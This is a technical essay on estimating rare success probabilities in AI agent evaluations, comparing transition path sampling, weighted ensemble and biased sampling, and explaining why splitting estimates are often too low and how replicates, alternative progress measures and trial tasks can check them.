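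Being able to change the event later would be useful in agent evaluations. Suppose the evaluator of the reproduction task discovers that the grader rejected correct figures in an unusual file format. They could regrade the saved results with the same weights instead of repeating weeks of runs. An evaluator who wants this option should keep every ended attempt with its own weight. If one walker instead represents 180 failures, as in the example above, changing its grade would add 0.9 to the estimate.

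### Transition path sampling

Dellago, Bolhuis, Chandler and colleagues developed transition path sampling in the late 1990s. It is mainly a way to find out how a rare change happens. For an agent, it would start from one successful trajectory and proceed as follows.

1. Choose one of its turns at random.
2. Restore the state at that turn and let the agent continue with fresh randomness.
3. If the new attempt succeeds, it becomes the current trajectory. If it fails, keep the old trajectory and count it again.
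4. Repeat many times.

If successful attempts differ in length, step 3 will produce a sample with too many long attempts. To correct this, when the new attempt has more turns than the old one, the evaluator should accept it only with probability (old number of turns)/(new number of turns).

This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the long run, each successful trajectory appears in proportion to the agent's probability of producing it, so the collection shows how the agent succeeds without help. On the reproduction task, about half of the trajectories would use the authors' model, from which the evaluator would learn that the milestones miss an important route.

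The reruns also show where success depends on luck. If 2% of reruns started just before a turn succeed, and 40% of those started just after it succeed, the agent did something unusual and important in that turn. These fractions estimate the committor, so they can help an evaluator choose a progress measure for splitting.

Transition path sampling needs a successful trajectory to start from, which the evaluator lacks. The evaluator can use an attempt in which an expert chose among the agent's suggested messages, since the agent could have produced the same messages by itself. The expert's influence fades as reruns replace more of the original trajectory.

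It may fade very slowly, because a rerun succeeds with a probability equal to the committor at the turn where it starts. If the evaluator of the reproduction task has a success by the main route, and starts each rerun at random from the beginning, M1 or M2, the committors are 0.0002, 0.002 and 0.02. Only about 1 in 135 reruns succeeds, and most of the successful ones keep the same installation and the same trained model. The first success with the authors' model takes about 2,700 reruns on average. Chemists can often regenerate the beginning of a path by running the simulation backwards from a later state, but evaluators can't do this with an agent.

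Transition path sampling measures only how common successful trajectories are relative to each other, so it cannot estimate the success rate p by itself. If every successful trajectory became ten times rarer, the distribution of sampled trajectories would stay the same.

Transition interface sampling adds the steps needed to estimate a probability. It applies the same procedure to attempts that reach the first level, measures the fraction that also reach the second, and repeats this for each level up to success. This is subset simulation with reruns instead of small changes to the random numbers.

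### Language-model outputs with extreme scores

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* obtains probabilities from transition path sampling differently, by gradually favouring texts with unusual scores. TinyStories-8M wrote the texts, which were 100-token continuations of a sentence about a rhinoceros. The two scores were the text's log probability and a readability index, which estimates the reader's age from word and sentence lengths. A model trained on children's stories should rarely write something that only a university student could read, so a high readability index is a simple example of unwanted behaviour.

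Let s(y) be the score of text y, and let b be the strength of the bias. The method samples from the tilted distribution

P_b(y) = P(y) × e^(b·s(y))/Z_b,

where P(y) is the model's own probability and Z_b is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

1. Start with a text from the model and a small bias.
2. Cut the text at a random token and let the model write a new ending.
3. If the new text has a higher score, keep it. If its score is lower by d, keep it with probability e^(−bd), and otherwise return to the old text.
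4. After many repetitions, increase the bias and continue from the current text.
5. Give each sample a weight that corrects for the bias, and add up the weights of the texts in the score range of interest.

A negative b favours low scores. The procedure can start without an example of the rare event, because each increase in the bias moves the texts a little closer to it.

For samples from a single bias, the weight is P(y)/P_b(y), which simplifies to Z_b × e^(−b·s(y)) because the model's probability for the text cancels. If b is 1, Z_b is 100 and a text has a score of 10, its weight is 100 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0045. Z_b is unknown and hard to estimate because it is the average of e^(b·s(y)) over the model's ordinary texts, and rare texts with high scores dominate this average. The paper uses a method from chemistry, the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, which pools the samples from all the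 biases and solves for all the values of Z_b together. This works well only if neighbouring biases produce overlapping ranges of scores.

For each score, the researchers used ten bias strengths in each direction and generated about 8 million new endings, averaging 50 tokens each. They compared the results with about 4 million complete texts from plain sampling, which contain about the same number of tokens in total. They discarded the first 10% of each chain and all samples from bias strengths at which a standard test suggested the chains had not settled.

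The estimates extended to texts orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could reach, and the confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower. But the estimates had not fully settled, and doubling the chain length changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. They also point out that plain sampling can't confirm the rarest estimates, because the plain samples contain no texts that rare.

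The samples also show that the least readable texts often repeat a single syllable dozens of times, and that the model gives some of them a surprisingly high probability. A program could therefore count repeated tokens while the model writes and stop such a text early. An evaluator could look for similar warning signs in an agent's rare successes.

Yang and colleagues compared this approach with their own on events whose probabilities they could check independently. It gave estimates for moderately frequent events, but never found an example of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this failure to the fact that each new text keeps the beginning of the old one, which makes it hard for the chain to reach isolated groups of texts that contain the event. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but their explanation is plausible and consistent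 with the slow movement between routes on the reproduction task.

The contrast with the readability results suggests that the score is crucial. Readability can rise gradually, whereas many events either happen or don't. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every failed attempt has the same score, and the bias has no effect until the chain finds a success by chance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* acknowledges that such cases need a smooth substitute that correlates well with the event.

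The method also takes far too much agent time when attempts are long. If a full attempt takes an hour, 8 million reruns of half an hour each would take more than 450 years of agent time. The method needs only the model's outputs, so an evaluator could in principle use it through a company's interface, but it would have to work with thousands of reruns instead of millions.

### Choosing between the methods

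Weighted ensemble is the most promising of the three methods for an agent with several routes to success, because it gives an unbiased estimate without an ordered list of milestones. So far, its measured gains are small and come only from short texts. Forward flux sampling adds little to splitting unless the evaluator wants a rate for an agent that runs continuously. Transition path sampling is most useful after splitting or expert help has produced a first success and the evaluator wants to know how else the agent might succeed.

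| Method | What the evaluator must save | What the evaluator must know or choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward flux sampling | The state at each first arrival at a level | An ordered progress measure and, for a rate, the length of the initial run | A rate, or the success probability if attempts have a definite start |
| Weighted ensemble | The state and weight of every walker at each checkpoint | Bins, in any order | The success probability, with weighted examples of success |
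| Transition path sampling | The state at every turn of the current successful attempt | One success to start from | Typical successes, but no probability |
| Transition path sampling with a bias | The state at every turn of the current attempt, and the scores of all samples | A score that rises gradually toward success | The probability of any range of scores, with examples |

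## Checking whether an estimate is probably too low

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but an evaluator usually runs the procedure only a few times. If a few very large estimates account for much of the average, most runs give a value that is too low.

Splitting behaves this way on the reproduction task. With 200 attempts per stage, 82% of replicates miss the second route, and their estimates centre on 1 in 10,000. Each attempt that finds the original authors' trained model adds 0.1 × 1/200, or 5 in 10,000. On average there are 200 × 0.001, or 0.2, of these attempts per replicate, so the mean estimate is

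1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 in 10,000,

which is exactly right. But about three-quarters of replicates give a lower value.

Estimates can also be skewed without separate routes. An estimate that multiplies many uncertain factors tends to be lognormal, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. If the estimate's relative variance is v, its logarithm has variance σ² = ln(1 + v). The median estimate is then 1/√(1 + v) times the mean, and the share of estimates below the mean is the probability that a standard normal variable is below σ/2. With a relative variance of 10, the median is 30% of the true value and 78% of estimates are too low.

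| Relative variance | Relative error | Median estimate, as a share of p | Estimates below p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 95% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 71% | 66% |
| 10 | 316% | 30% | 78% |
| 100 | 1,000% | 10% | 86% |

Even adaptive splitting with the committor as its progress measure gives somewhat skewed estimates. Bréhier and colleagues note that the estimate approaches a lognormal distribution with σ² = ln(1/p)/n when p shrinks as the number of attempts n grows. For p = 2 in 10,000 and 100 attempts, σ² is only 0.085, so the median is 96% of p and 56% of estimates are too low. Rarity alone therefore adds little skew here, and the large errors come from routes or states that the runs seldom reach.

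### Apparent bias

Glasserman and colleagues took the term "apparent bias" from work on importance sampling. Their theorem also shows where the estimate settles. With many replicates, but still too few for any of them to reach the states that are rare at a level and common among later successes, it will very probably be close to

p × (share of successes that avoid these states).

On the reproduction task, this share is one half, which gives the typical estimate of 1 in 10,000. If nearly all successes pass through the rare states, the typical estimate can be too low by any factor.

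A long run does not rule out an estimate that is far too low. In the queueing experiment, the simulation ran for 16 hours and the estimate was still up to five orders of magnitude too low. Nearly the same code had reached an accuracy of 20% in under ten minutes on problems that suited splitting.

Two-channel experiments by Bréhier and colleagues show what accounts for the missing probability. The table compares two of their progress measures in the rarest case they tabulate, with all probabilities in units of 1 in 10 billion.

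| | Distance from the start | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions with an estimate above zero | 62% | 92% |
| Of these, all successes used the upper channel | 51% | 0.04% |
| Average estimate in those repetitions | 1.5 | 1,400 |
| Of these, all successes used the lower channel | 48% | 99% |
| Average estimate in those repetitions | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Average over all repetitions | 0.62 | 0.68 |

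The two overall averages agree, as unbiased estimates should. But with horizontal position as the measure, about 2,200 of the six million repetitions account for roughly three-quarters of the average. An evaluator who ran 100 repetitions with this measure would have a 96% chance of getting none this large, and would typically estimate about a quarter of the true probability. At a lower temperature, where the event is rarer, the confidence intervals from the three measures still disagreed after six million repetitions.

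To help isolate the cause, Bréhier and colleagues used a second landscape that they could adjust to give the particle either one path to the goal or two. With one path, four different progress measures gave equally variable estimates. With two paths and about the same probability of success, horizontal position, the only measure that treated the two paths differently, gave much more variable estimates than the other three.

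Importance sampling has the same problem when the proposal distribution gives too little probability to a route to success. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that the instability may not show up in the data until the evaluator has generated a massive number of samples.

### Why confidence intervals miss as well

The large estimates that raise the mean also account for most of the variance. If the sample misses them, both the average and its estimated error are too low.

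On the reproduction task, the true standard deviation of one replicate is about 2.5 in 10,000, but only about 0.65 in 10,000 among replicates that miss the second route. If ten replicates all miss it, which happens 14% of the time, a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 in 10,000 and excludes the true value.

The upper end of such an interval is also limited. For a given average, replicates that are never negative have the largest spread when one of them accounts for the whole total and the rest are zero, and the standard error then equals the average. The upper end of a 95% interval based on the normal distribution is therefore at most about three times the average (1 + 1.96), and the limit at 99% is about 3.6 times. Neither interval can contain the true value if the estimate is 100,000 times too low.

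Evaluators should fix the number of replicates and their weights in advance. Giving more weight to replicates or methods with a smaller estimated variance favours those that missed a route to success. Stopping as soon as the estimated relative error falls below a target also favours them, because the estimated error falls soonest when no large value has appeared.

### A lower bound but no upper bound

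Unbiasedness does provide one guarantee for any sample size. If X is an unbiased estimate that is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(X ≥ p/δ) ≤ δ.

If X reached p/δ with probability greater than δ, those cases alone would make its mean larger than p. The evaluator can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that p is greater than δX. For example, if the estimate is 2 in 10,000, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is greater than 1 in 100,000. This holds even if the progress measure or proposal is poor, as long as the estimate is unbiased.

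Independent replicates can give a stronger bound. By Markov's inequality, each replicate has at most a 30% chance of being as large as p/0.3. The median of 15 replicates is that large only if at least eight of them are, which has at most a 5% chance. So p is greater than 0.3 times the median with 95% confidence. On the reproduction task, the median is usually about 1 in 10,000, which gives a lower bound of about 3 in 100,000.

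These bounds can support a claim that an agent completes a task at least a certain fraction of the time. Claiming that it can't complete the task, or almost never does, requires an upper bound, which an unbiased estimate doesn't provide on its own. For example, if the true success rate is p, an estimate that equals 1,000p with probability 0.1% and zero otherwise is unbiased, but it is almost always zero whatever p is.

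An agent could produce a similar result. Suppose that 1.5% of attempts begin in an unusual way that always leads to success. If a splitting run starts with 200 attempts, there is about a 5% chance that none of them begins this way. The later stages start from copies of those attempts, so they would almost certainly miss it too. The evaluator might then report 1 in 10,000 when the true success probability is at least 150 in 10,000. Without further assumptions, splitting therefore can't establish an upper bound much lower than the one from 200 complete runs that all failed.

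### What an upper bound requires

One sufficient assumption is a limit on the true relative variance. If the average of the replicates has relative variance v, Cantelli's inequality says that

P(average ≤ (1 − t)p) ≤ v/(v + t²).

If v = 0.01, a relative error of 10%, then p is less than about 1.8 times the average with 95% confidence. If the relative error is above 23%, the inequality gives no upper bound at this confidence level. One splitting replicate on the reproduction task has a relative error of 123%, so the evaluator would need at least 29 replicates to get any bound and about 150 to get the bound of 1.8 times the average. These calculations require v to be the true relative variance or an upper bound on it. The evaluator can't use the sample variance instead, because it is also too small when the estimate is much too low.

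One could also assume that there are enough attempts for the errors to be normally distributed. The proofs that errors become normal with enough attempts have their own conditions. For adaptive splitting, Cérou and colleagues assume that the process moves continuously and that the chance of success from every possible starting state is above some fixed positive number. For the weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues assume that every bin keeps a fixed share of the walkers as their number grows. On the reproduction task, nearly normal errors would require dozens of attempts that find the authors' model, and one replicate averages 0.2 such attempts.

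Cérou and colleagues also prove that, for any number of attempts n, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 6/n. This bound limits the absolute error, so it is of little use when the probability is small. An evaluator would need about 120 million attempts to show with this bound that p is within 0.001 of the estimate, with 95% confidence, whereas 3,000 complete runs that all fail are enough to show that p is below 0.001.

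The evaluator can also use knowledge of the task to argue that every success must pass through states like those the runs have reached. For the reproduction task, this would mean ruling out every way to get a trained model other than training one. The argument is easier if the evaluator blocks internet access, but doing so changes the success probability being estimated.

### Running independent replicates

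The checks below can show that an estimate is unreliable. None of them can show that the runs have missed nothing.

The evaluator should start by running independent replicates. On the reproduction task, the chance that 15 replicates all miss the second route is 0.819¹⁵, or just under 5%, so an evaluator needs 15 replicates for a 95% chance of seeing this route at least once.

Fifteen replicates use 9,000 attempts at single stages. Their average has a relative error of about 32%, compared with about 75% for 9,000 complete runs. Bréhier and colleagues recommend running many replicates with relatively few attempts each, because replicates can run in parallel. If the variance falls in proportion to the total number of attempts, dividing those attempts among more replicates doesn't make the average less accurate.

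The number of replicates also determines how common a route could be and still go unseen. Fifteen replicates include 3,000 attempts from M1. If none of them finds a second route, its probability from M1 is at most about 3/3,000, or 0.001, with 95% confidence. Such a route could still add 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, to the success rate, which is as much as the main route adds. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the main route's contribution takes about 150 replicates. These figures are optimistic because the 200 attempts from M1 in each replicate start from only about 20 different installations, which makes a route that depends on an unusual installation easier to miss.

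The evaluator should average the replicates themselves, not their logarithms. Averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean, which for lognormal estimates approaches the median. With a relative variance of 10, the geometric mean would settle at 30% of p however many replicates there were. A confidence interval calculated from the logarithms, as recommended earlier for subset simulation, also covers the median. Multiplying both ends by e^(σ²/2) gives an approximate interval for the mean, but only if the estimates are lognormal and σ² is well estimated, which is unlikely when some replicates have missed a route.

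Another useful check is how much the average depends on the largest replicate. Suppose one of 15 replicates gives 6 in 10,000 and the others give 1 in 10,000. The average is 1.33 in 10,000, and without the largest replicate it falls by a quarter. A fall this large means that the evaluator needs to run more replicates and keep the large value rather than discard it as an outlier. If no replicate gives a large value, the estimate may still be too low, because most small sets of replicates that have missed a route also look like this.

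### Counting distinct ancestors

Next, the evaluator should trace the successes back and count how many different attempts they descend from at each level, because copies of the same attempt add little information.

In one run by Bréhier and colleagues, all 20 final attempts descended from two of the original ones. They also found that the successes within a repetition of 100 attempts nearly always used the same route as each other. Finding a single route among the successes in one repetition is therefore weak evidence that no other route exists.

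On the reproduction task, when a replicate finds the authors' model once, about 18 of its 22 successes are copies of that one attempt. Twenty-two is the most successes the evaluator is likely to see in any replicate, but four-fifths of this replicate's estimate depends on a single event. The evaluator can see this immediately from the count of ancestors, but not from the final success rate.

The same records can show which route each ancestor took. If most ancestors of the successes took a route that was rare among the runs that reached an earlier level, the progress measure probably ranks that route too low.

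### Keeping replicates that die out

The average must include the zeros from replicates that die out because no attempt reaches the next level. In the two-channel experiment, 38% of the repetitions that used distance from the start as the measure gave an estimate of zero. Leaving these out would have raised the average from 0.62 to 1.0 in 10 billion.

The share of repetitions that give an estimate of zero is a poor guide to the quality of a progress measure. Horizontal position produced zeros in only 8% of repetitions, but it was the worse measure because it nearly always led attempts into the lower channel. Distance from the start produced more zeros because it sent many attempts into the upper channel, where they could get stuck in a dip near the end and die out. An evaluator who chose the measure with fewer zeros would have chosen the one more likely to give an estimate that was too low.

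A replicate that stops because a server failed is different, since its result is missing. The evaluator can repeat it if the fault was unrelated to the agent's progress. The evaluator should set the rule for telling the two cases apart before the runs begin.

### Repeating the estimate with another progress measure

Splitting is unbiased for any valid progress measure, so two measures must give the same estimate on average, as must two choices of bins in a weighted ensemble. If their confidence intervals don't overlap, either the procedure contains a mistake or at least one of them needs more replicates. Bréhier and colleagues recommend using several measures and adding replicates until the intervals overlap.

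The second measure should favour different unfinished attempts from the first. In the earlier example of the reproduction task, where 5% of agents that install the software go to the authors' website, the evaluator could count reaching the website as equal to training the model. On average, half the attempts at level 2 would then be at the website, and a replicate would miss the second route about 13% of the time, compared with 82% for the original milestones. A few replicates with each measure would probably reveal the difference.

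When two measures give different estimates, the lower estimate often has the narrower interval, for the reasons given above, so the evaluator should not use interval width to choose between them. Always reporting the higher estimate would bias the result upward. It is better to run more replicates with both measures, or to average the estimates with weights chosen beforehand. Agreement is also limited evidence, since two measures that both leave out the website can give similar estimates that are both too low.

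### Testing the procedure on a task with a known rate

The checks so far are meant to detect routes that the runs have missed. Testing the procedure on an easier task can also reveal mistakes that bias it, such as lost state or wrong weights. Success on that task should be common enough to measure with plain runs, so that the two estimates can be compared. At a success rate of 5%, 400 complete runs produce about 20 successes and give a relative error of about 22%. This is enough to reveal an error of a factor of three or more, but a 20% error would go unnoticed.

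A small error in the trial matters because it may grow as the task gets harder. Bréhier and colleagues deliberately mishandled ties in adaptive splitting. For an event with a probability of 3.6 in 10,000, which they had confirmed with 600 million plain runs, the average estimate was 1.74 in 10,000, about half the true value. When they made the event rarer, with a probability of 1.2 in 10 billion, the same mistake made the average nearly 90 times too low.

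The trial task should also have more than one way to succeed, including one that does not score highly on the progress measure. An arithmetic exercise with a single sequence of steps could confirm that the software multiplies and copies correctly, but it would give little evidence about missed routes on the reproduction task. A better trial might be to reproduce an easier paper whose authors have also published a trained model.

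Yang and colleagues did this with short texts, using events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately by another method. A high effective sample size is not a substitute for such a test, because it can be high even when the simulation has missed a route to success.

### Reporting the spread of estimates

A trial with a known rate also lets the evaluator measure how far individual estimates typically are from the truth. The usual summary is the average squared relative error, but it can be misleading when calculated from a limited number of repetitions. Yang and colleagues point out that an underestimate, even one of zero, adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged. An estimate of 10 times the true rate adds 81, and one of 100 times the true rate adds 9,801. The true average can therefore depend on overestimates so rare that a hundred repetitions contain none. A method that usually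 gives values far too low can then look better than one with moderate errors in both directions.

They instead use the quantile log error. The error of one estimate is

|log₁₀(estimate/p)|,

which counts powers of ten. An estimate of 10p and one of p/10 both have an error of 1. An estimate of zero has an infinite error. The quantile log error is the 95th percentile of these errors over many repetitions, so a value of 1 means that at least 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth.

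For plain Monte Carlo with 600 runs of the reproduction task, the quantile log error is infinite because 89% of estimates are zero. It becomes finite only at about 15,000 runs, when no more than 5% of estimates are zero. For splitting with 200 attempts per stage, the error is just under 1.

This last value shows a weakness of the measure for checking whether estimates are too low. An estimate of half the true value has an error of only 0.3, so missing the second route barely changes the score. The measure also treats overestimates and underestimates the same way. An evaluator should therefore also report the median of estimate/p, the share of estimates below p, and the share that are zero.

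Estimating a 95th percentile also takes many repetitions. Yang and colleagues allowed 64,000 samples for each event and method, enough for 500 estimates using 128 samples each. With 15 replicates, the 95th percentile is practically the largest error observed. For long agent attempts, the evaluator may have to measure the 95th percentile in a fast simulation or on a much shorter task.

On the hard task itself, p is unknown, so the evaluator cannot calculate the quantile log error. Replacing p with the average of the replicates would measure only how closely the replicates agree, and replicates that all miss the same route agree well. For the reproduction task, an evaluator might write: "Fifteen replicates gave an average of 2 in 10,000 and a median of 1 in 10,000. None gave zero. Three replicates found the authors' trained model, and each gave about 6 in 10,000. With 95% confidence, the success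 probability is above 3 in 100,000. We have no upper bound that allows for routes our runs did not find."
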